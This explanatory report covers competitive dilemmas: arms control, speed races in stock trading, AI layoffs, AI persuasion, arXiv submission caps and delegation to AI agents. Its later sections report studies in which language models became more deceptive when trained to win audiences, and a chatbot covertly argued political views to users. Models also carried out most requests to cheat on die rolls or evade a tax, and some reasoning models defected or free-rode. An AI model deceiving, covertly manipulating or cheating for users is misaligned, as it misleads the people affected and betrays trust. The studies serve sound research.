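In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Washington gave no formal reply before the treaty expired, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). DW reported that President Donald Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one. American officials objected that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. On 11 February 2026, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that his country would respect the limits only as long as the United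 States did.

That promise is a form of conditional cooperation. Each side could abandon it quickly because both have missiles with room for more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each could add.

| Possible additional warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

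Bombers could take on weapons within days or weeks, while refitting American submarines would take many months. Without data exchanges, planners on each side are more likely to assume the worst about the other, which is the security dilemma Jervis described.

Talks have made little progress since. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported in July that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had accused Washington of choosing an arms race. On 20 October he said he saw no basis for resuming talks on arms control, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits or timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi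 and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

China's growing arsenal makes a new treaty harder to design. Some American strategists want enough weapons to face Russia and China at once, while Russia expects equality with the United States. Unless China has no weapons, no treaty can let the United States match its two rivals combined and also let Russia match the United States. China has long argued that the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen. Trump said, however, that China would want the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in exchange for a halt to China's build-up.

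Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposes a simpler first step in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The three countries, with Britain and France, would freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Countries could check much of the first promise by using satellites to count missile launchers and bombers. The second would be much harder to check, because the warheads are inside the missiles and inspectors are unlikely to be allowed in to count them.

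## Firms racing for profit: faster trading and automated work

Firms can end up in races that none of them wants, as states do, but firms have a government above them that could change the rules. In high-speed stock trading, firms pay for faster equipment because their rivals do, and economists have measured how much money they are competing for. Firms may also be replacing workers with AI faster than is good for their own profits, though the argument for this is mostly theoretical.

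### How a stale price starts a race

Trading firms called market makers post prices at which they will buy or sell a share at any moment, and they earn the small gap between the two prices, known as the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the American stock market for $100.00 each. Stock prices then jump on another exchange, so each share in the fund is now worth $100.05. Until the market maker cancels its offer, anyone who buys at the old, or stale, price gains 5 cents a share. The market maker tries to cancel before its rivals can buy, and all of them use fairly simple computer programs because more elaborate ones would react too slowly.

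Most exchanges process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so one firm wins the race even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and has the same equipment. If ten equally fast firms react and one of them posted the stale price, that firm cancels in time only one time in ten. Market makers cover the losses from failed cancellations by charging investors a wider spread.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) described the contest for speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year from trading on stale prices, and they split it equally when they are equally fast. A faster connection costs $3 million a year, and if only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

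| | Rival keeps its old connection | Rival buys a faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its old connection | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Firm buys a faster one | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Buying is better whatever the rival does, but if both firms buy, neither is faster and they have spent $6 million competing for the same $10 million. When a faster connection comes along, they face the same choice again. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Microwave links made the cable obsolete within about three years.

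Budish and colleagues studied a common trading opportunity, a gap between the price of stock market futures in Chicago and the price of a matching fund in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the typical profit from exploiting one hardly changed, so firms had to be faster to make about the same amount.

### What the races cost

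Ordinary market data don't show these races because they leave out the traders who arrived too late. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) studied about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, sent on 43 trading days from August to October 2015. Britain's financial regulator had ordered the exchange to hand them over. The messages included the exchange's replies to traders who had failed to buy or cancel in time, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

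| Races on the London Stock Exchange, 2015 | |
|---|---|
| Races in each of the 100 largest companies' shares | 537 a day, about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume in those companies | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Total prizes in UK share trading | About £60 million a year |

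The prizes come to about 42 pence for every £10,000 traded, too little for a household saving for retirement to notice. Large investors have more reason to care. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut what investors pay to trade immediately by 17 per cent. Investors still pay less than they did when people traded shares by shouting across a floor, so the objections to the speed race don't extend to computer trading in general.

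Extending the London results to the world's stock markets gives total prizes of about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as one race. The estimate is rough because it comes from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and other assets. The prizes only move money from one trader to another. The waste is what firms spend trying to win them, which the estimate does not include and firms keep secret.

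### Auctions and delays

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. In this kind of batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel a stale offer. If it doesn't, rivals have to outbid each other for the shares, which pushes the price towards $100.05 and leaves little profit. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals gains from its speed only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand.

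Exchanges can also keep trading continuously but delay some orders. In June 2019 the German exchange Eurex began delaying orders to buy or sell at a posted price, while letting market makers change their prices at once. For options on French shares, the delay was three thousandths of a second. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) found that the spread, the gap between posted buying and selling prices, narrowed by 15.9 per cent and that fast traders became less active. But the spread that traders actually paid narrowed by only 0.6 per cent, and trading volume fell by 5.1 per cent. Some fast traders may have moved to Euronext, a competing exchange with no delay. Spreads narrowed there too, however, which makes it harder to say how much of the improvement came from the delay.

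The effects of a delay depend on its design. A Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, let traders avoid its delay if they paid a fee and placed large enough orders, and spreads there widened. Delays may also do little to reduce spending on speed, because traders still compete to be first once the delay ends. In a laboratory market described in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), delaying only the orders that exploit stale prices cut investment in speed by an average of 20 per cent, while delaying everyone equally didn't reduce it.

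The best evidence on batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held an auction every five seconds until March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea. After the switch, market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders rose by 36.4 per cent. A fall in their other costs and profits offset much of this, so investors paid about 5 per cent more to trade. For the least-traded shares, the two effects cancelled out.

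Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) concluded the opposite, that the same switch saved investors between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year. The academic study is preferable, partly because Citadel Securities is a large trading firm that profits from continuous markets, and partly because of the firm's methods. It compared Taiwan with Hong Kong as a whole instead of matching similar companies, and it inferred the spread from how much prices moved over two minutes. It did find that traders were offering more than twice as many shares across the five best prices. Indriawan and colleagues looked only at the best price, where the number of shares on offer fell slightly, so both findings could be true. The switch also came just as the pandemic hit, which neither comparison can fully correct for.

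Batch auctions and delays don't require traders to trust each other, because the exchange imposes the rule on all of them. But exchanges have reasons to keep the race going. They earn fees on trading volume, which rose in Taiwan after the switch, and many sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own. By 2021 only one American exchange operator had permission to hold frequent batch auctions, and it planned to run them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. A regulator would probably be needed to end the race across a whole market.

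### When layoffs cost other firms their customers

People who lose their jobs spend less, and most of the lost sales belong to firms other than the one that laid them off. A firm that replaces a worker with AI therefore keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the loss in sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which this leads firms to automate more than is good for their own profits.

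Suppose four identical firms each employ 100 people at $50,000 a year, and AI can do each job for $35,000. Replacing a worker saves a firm $15,000 a year. The worker finds other income worth half the old wage, losing $25,000 a year, and so spends $20,000 less on the four firms' products. Each firm loses $5,000 in sales. The firm that replaced the worker still gains $10,000, while its three rivals lose $15,000 in total. The table shows how a firm's yearly profit changes if it replaces all its workers or none.

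| Rivals that automate | Firm keeps its workers | Firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | +$1.0 million |
| One | −$0.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| Two | −$1.0 million | No change |
| Three | −$1.5 million | −$0.5 million |

Each firm earns $1 million more by automating than by keeping its workers, whatever its rivals do. Yet if all four automate, each earns $500,000 less than if none did. The owners lose along with the workers, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma with each other as well as a conflict with their staff.

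In general, let s be the saving from replacing one worker, ℓ the resulting loss in sales across all firms, and N the number of firms. A firm gains by automating if s > ℓ/N, but the firms lose as a group if s < ℓ. In this example, a monopoly would bear the whole $20,000 loss, so it would keep its workers. With 100 firms sharing the same customers, each would bear only $200. Competition, which usually protects customers, therefore makes this problem worse.

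Real firms rarely replace everyone, because some jobs are harder to automate than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this by making each further job more expensive to automate. In their example, AI costs 30 per cent of a worker's wage, laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. If the industry has many firms, they automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profit. More productive AI widens this gap, because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all of them automate.

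### Which remedies work in the model

The four firms can't easily solve the problem by agreement. Each would gain by breaking a promise to keep its workers, and the others could hardly check how much it had automated. Retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but it is weak here because automation is expensive to reverse. The next table applies other remedies to the example.

| Remedy | A firm's calculation for one worker | Result |
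|---|---|---|
| None | Saves $15,000, loses $5,000 in sales | Automates |
| Universal basic income | Unchanged, since everyone gets the payment either way | Automates |
| 30% tax on profits | Keeps $7,000 of the $10,000 gain | Automates |
| Workers receive half of profits | Acts as if it lost about $7,100 in sales | Automates |
| Retraining that restores 80% of the old wage | Saves $15,000, loses $2,000 in sales | Automates, and all four firms gain |
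| Tax of $15,000 on each automated job | Loses $5,000 after tax | Keeps its workers |

The tax on automation works because it charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose, in this example three times $5,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only such a tax fully corrects the problem. Retraining does well in the table because the firms there automate everything or nothing. When some jobs are harder to automate than others, retraining reduces excess automation but eliminates it only if laid-off workers recover all their pay. The tax could pay for retraining and then fall as workers found better jobs.

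A government would still have to decide what counts as an automated job, and firms might move the work abroad to avoid the tax. If laid-off workers later earned more than before, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. The comparison also covers only each remedy's effect on the incentive to automate. A basic income doesn't change that incentive, but it would still help people who lost their jobs.

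### How far to trust the model

The model depends most on what happens to the money that workers no longer receive. In the example, $35,000 of each lost wage goes to AI suppliers and $15,000 to the firm's owners. In the basic version of the model, none of it comes back as sales. But suppliers also have staff and shareholders. If the people who received the $50,000 spent half of it on the four firms' products, that would more than replace the lost $20,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the dilemma can survive when owners spend part of their profits, but they don't trace the money paid to AI suppliers.

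The dilemma also arises only if workers spend a lot on the products of the firms that lay them off. If they spent 2 per cent of their income on the four firms' products instead of 80 per cent, each layoff would cost the firms $500 in sales, and automating would raise their combined profit. So a single industry is unlikely to face this dilemma on its own. Layoffs in many industries at once could create it, because each industry would lose sales when the others cut jobs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that their model therefore understates the danger. But governments and central banks usually respond to a fall in spending on that scale with tax cuts, public spending or lower interest rates, and the model has no central bank.

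In the basic model, firms also keep making as much as before and cut prices until everything sells. The losses are therefore in money, and anyone who still has an income can buy more with it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make a similar point, acknowledging that their measure understates what consumers gain when AI raises output. The assumption that laid-off workers lose income has better support, since studies of past mass layoffs found large and lasting falls in earnings.

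### Jobs in late 2026

Some firms have cut many jobs and credited AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block laid off nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

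The count could be wrong in either direction. A company cutting costs for other reasons may prefer to credit AI, while one that stops hiring because of AI announces no layoffs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to report in August 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. AI also creates work. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend.

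Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. People who have given up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the low rate could leave out some who lost their jobs to AI. One economist Rainey quotes concluded instead that employers couldn't find enough people to hire.

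Little in the report suggests that AI caused the job losses. The largest loss it lists, 31,000 jobs, was in leisure and hospitality, where AI replaces few workers. Investment in AI helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. The net loss of 6,000 jobs is also far smaller than the survey's margin of error of more than 100,000.

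Prices had also risen 3.7 per cent in a year, when they should have been falling or rising slowly if layoffs were depriving firms of customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas name falling profits during mass layoffs as the clearest sign of the trap, and they wrote in March 2026 that displacement had not yet reached the necessary scale. Goldman Sachs's count suggests that it still hasn't. If all 208,000 people had earned $50,000 a year and were still missing half of it, their combined loss would be about $5 billion a year, or about 0.025 per cent of the roughly $20 trillion that American consumers spend annually.

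## AI in the contest for customers, votes and attention

Two campaigns in an election compete for shares of the vote that always add up to 100 per cent, so one gains only what the other loses. Sellers with the same pool of customers and publishers with the same readers are in much the same position. If misleading messages win more support than honest ones, both sides have a reason to mislead, but neither is ahead once both do it.

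Suppose two campaigns would split 100 votes evenly if both were honest, and a campaign that lies takes 5 votes from an honest rival. Lying also takes up staff time, leads to embarrassing fact-checks and drives away a few donors, which each campaign considers as bad as losing 2 votes.

| | Rival is honest | Rival lies |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign is honest | 50, 50 | 45, 53 |
| Campaign lies | 53, 45 | 48, 48 |

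Lying leaves a campaign 3 votes better off whatever its rival does, so both lie. They split the vote as before, but both are worse off because lying also harms the campaign that does it. Without that harm, this would not be a prisoner's dilemma for the campaigns. Each would get 50 whether both lied or neither did, so they would have no reason of their own to agree to stop. The whole loss would fall on voters, who would have to choose using false information.

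AI could start such a contest by making lies easier to produce. If lying took effort that could otherwise win 6 votes, a campaign that lied alone would end up with 49 votes, and both campaigns would do better to stay honest.

### Training AI to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win an audience also makes it more deceptive. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for competition that makes everyone give up something they value. El and Zou had two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful.

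Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories. Each person read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing models in two ways. The simpler method trained a model to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced them. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

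| Results of training with text feedback | Audience choices won against the untrained version | Messages with false content, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

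One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The share of campaign statements containing populist rhetoric, such as a promise to resist "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became slightly more common. The only measure that improved was Llama's rate of false social media posts.

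El and Zou also had the two trained versions of each model compete with each other. In elections, the text-feedback version led the other trained version by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 4.0 points over the untrained model. As in the payoff table, most of the advantage disappeared when the rival was trained too. Both trained versions also made more false claims than the untrained model.

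### What the simulations leave open

The paper's headline figures make the rise in deception look larger than it was. A 188.6 per cent increase in Qwen's social media disinformation amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. In sales, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from roughly 9 in 1,024 to 13. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. Qwen's vote share rose only 2.4 points with the training that produced that 22.3 per cent rise.

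GPT-4o was a reasonable judge, agreeing with human reviewers on 88 of 100 examples, though it missed some of the subtler encouragement of risky behaviour. El and Zou averaged three rounds of judging, but that doesn't measure how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

A repeat of the experiment used a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life story. The trained models won again, and populism and misleading sales pitches increased by nearly a fifth on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Competition therefore produces more of whatever the audience rewards, which varies between simulated audiences and is not always lies.

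Real people chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the simulated result. The match supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch will sell. It doesn't show that real voters reward false statements, because voters may know the facts and punish a candidate who gets them wrong.

### How well AI persuades real people

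In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something unrelated, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

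AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. After a text conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

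The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the experiments, people changed their minds more when they heard more checkable claims, whether or not the claims were true. They were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied.

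False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, which suggests a different motive for deception from the one in the simulations. A campaign with plenty of true things to say gains little by adding lies, but one that skips fact-checking to save money, or runs out of good arguments, can use false claims and be about as persuasive. The researchers did not assign true and false claims at random, so other differences between the conversations could have affected the result.

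Most of the effect on opinion also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

People in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. A third group received no persuasion.

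| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support in an imaginary referendum | 1 point | 21 points |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, though the more sensitive five-point scale showed a slight effect. The chatbot had few chances to persuade people covertly. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the message, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics. Even among people who received the message, the estimated shift was only 0.09 on the five-point scale, far below 0.49.

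A determined company might do better by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, or by having it push harder. But basic income was an easier subject than most, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up in conversations about work and money. A chatbot would have fewer chances to bring up abortion or immigration, and users' views on them would be harder to change.

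### When both campaigns have AI

The two studies suggest that AI can be very persuasive once someone agrees to talk to it, but that few people will. If a campaign got 5 per cent of voters to have an open conversation that shifted their support by 21 points, it would gain about 1 point overall. If its rival did the same with equally good AI, the gains would cancel out, and both would have paid for the conversations. If the rival reached only 3 per cent, the first campaign would have a net gain of about 0.4 points. That advantage would come from reaching more people, through money, contact lists or access to a messaging platform, rather than from having a better case. Because the effects fade, both campaigns would have to keep paying until polling day.

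This calculation assumes that opposing arguments cancel out. Neither study tested this, because no participant heard rival AI persuaders on the same question. Hearing both sides could also leave voters better informed, though Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. But the same researchers point out that equal access for campaigns would still leave considerable power with AI companies, which decide what positions their models will argue for.

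### arXiv and the cost of cheap writing

AI also makes it easier to compete for scientists' attention. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before other experts have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check each submission. Their time is a commons, because a researcher gets the credit for an extra paper while checking it delays everyone else's.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an arXiv announcement, reported that monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Before AI, the work of writing a paper limited how many one person could submit. From 1 October 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it looked for better methods. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*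 (Times Higher Education, 2026). That was a 4 per cent increase on September, compared with an average of about 3 per cent a month over the previous two years. One month of data can't show how many papers would have been submitted without the limit.

A limit on each person restricts the total only if the number of people is also limited. At two papers each, about 21,000 submitters could produce October's total. The physics blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the rule by having different co-authors submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Even without such tactics, growth among ordinary users can outweigh cuts among heavy ones. If 9,900 researchers each submit one paper a month and 100 each submit ten, the total is 10,900. The limit cuts this to 10,100. If AI then helps 1,000 of the 9,900 write a second paper, which the rule allows,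 the total rises to 11,100.

The limit could still help the moderators. In 404 Media, Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If the limit stops those authors, the workload could fall even as the total rises. Since January 2026, arXiv has also required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, which is closer to the way Törbel kept outsiders off its pasture. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

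The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based the limit on how much its volunteers can read, not on how much science people are doing. With AI, getting from a question to a result can take days instead of months, so a productive researcher may have three good papers in a month. The limit applies equally to good and bad papers, and rejected papers count towards it too. Better screening would address this objection, but it would require either more moderators or tools that can reliably judge quality.

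### Laws, platform rules and reputation

In the campaign example, lying gains 3 votes, so a penalty deters it only if the expected loss is greater than that. Advertising law comes closest to meeting this condition. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, which could cover the invented claim that a watch case was silicone. Buyers can also inspect the product when it arrives, complain and return it.

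Voters can't take back their votes if they learn after polling day that a candidate lied. American courts strongly protect political speech even when it is false, and in 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements. But Britain forbids false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and in 2010 judges removed Phil Woolas from Parliament for breaking this law. Losing a seat is a severe enough penalty to deter such lies even if detection is uncertain, but the law doesn't cover false claims about policy.

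AI companies can refuse to let election campaigns train their models. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They met no comparable barrier for sales or social media. They could still train Qwen and Llama on election material because they could download those models and run them themselves. A company's rules therefore restrain only campaigns that need that company's models.

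Concern for its reputation gives a company some reason not to use covert persuasion in a chatbot that people use every day. In the covert persuasion experiment, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, so a company might accept the damage to its reputation. A campaign that contacts each voter once risks even less, especially if voters can't recognise false claims.

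Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions over time and look for political changes in its answers. This would make cheating easier to detect without relying on users to notice it. It would work best for public chatbots, which auditors can question freely. Auditors could check a campaign's private messages only if the campaign or the recipients shared them.

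## Handing decisions to AI agents

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, now write code, make bookings and place orders. Guilt, anger and refusals to obey restrain people from defecting, but they may not work the same way when a machine makes the choice. For example, a campaign manager might tell an AI agent to win votes without ever deciding to lie. If the agent invents a claim, the manager can truthfully say that nobody asked for it.

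### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and ten reported sixes earn 60. Other researchers have found that cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging on public transport.

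In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported their own die rolls, and the rest had a computer program report for them. Those who used the program instructed it by writing a rule for each number on the die, choosing example data for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
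| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a program that followed their rules | About 75% |
| Through a program that learned from examples they chose | About 50% |
| Through a program with a goal set on a dial | About 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate. Turning a dial towards profit lets people cheat without spelling out the lie, as they would have to if they wrote a rule to report every 2 as a 6. Köbis and colleagues argue that this vagueness makes cheating feel less wrong. Participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern, so the experiment doesn't establish that guilt made the difference. The profit setting may also have suggested to participants that cheating was allowed.

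In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. In the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and they asked machines for it about as often as they asked humans. But the machines complied much more often when asked to cheat as much as possible. Language models carried out about 95 per cent of these requests in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in a second task about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross. Humans carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money.

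The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. Reminding them that dishonesty is unfair reduced cheating, but explicitly prohibiting them from misreporting die rolls, at the end of the user's instructions, reduced it most. A company would struggle to write such a prohibition for every way an agent could cheat.

### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

People may also feel less guilt when the other player is a machine. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which 1,975 people played against another person or an AI program. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

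| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, as second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Distrust doesn't explain the gap in cooperation, because people expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would. In the stag hunt, where exploiting a cooperator doesn't pay, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In another game, people who exploited a kind AI felt significantly less guilty than those who exploited a kind person. Guilt can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by removing the gain from exploiting a cooperator, but not for a player who feels no guilt towards machines.

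Taking points from a program may seem harmless because it has no use for money, so Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution. People still exploited the AI in the trust game, although they cooperated more than before in the game of chicken. None of the experiments tested an agent whose losses a particular person would bear, as with a personal assistant.

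### How language models play social dilemmas

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Each model played a one-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times.

| Share of games in which the model cooperated | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
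| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95% | 16% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, two versions) | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two modes) | 100% | 96% |

Defecting earns more in a single round, which may be why the reasoning models chose it, but they also did badly in a ten-round public goods game. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less, like the conditional cooperators in human experiments. Claude's results show that reasoning does not have to make a model selfish.

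Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, added moral stakes in games called MoralSim. In one, two AI companies choose whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. If 100 people adopt a model, the companies get 50 users each when both respect privacy. If only one violates privacy, it gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both do, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. Across all the moral stories, cooperation ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. All nine models cooperated more than they did in the same games without a moral story. They cooperated less when a low payoff could eliminate them.

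*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six games. In one, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves and made the best choice for the two players combined 61 per cent of the time. The average was 77 per cent in chicken, 57 per cent in the stag hunt and 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent.

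These rankings are out of date, since all the models in the three studies are from 2025 or earlier. They also depend heavily on the experiment, as the results for GPT-4o show.

| Experiment | How often GPT-4o cooperated |
|---|---|
| One-round prisoner's dilemma (Li and Shirado) | 95% |
| Repeated games without a moral story (Backmann and colleagues) | 20% |
| Repeated games with a moral story (Backmann and colleagues) | 68% |
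| High-stakes prisoner's dilemmas (Cobben and colleagues) | 79% |

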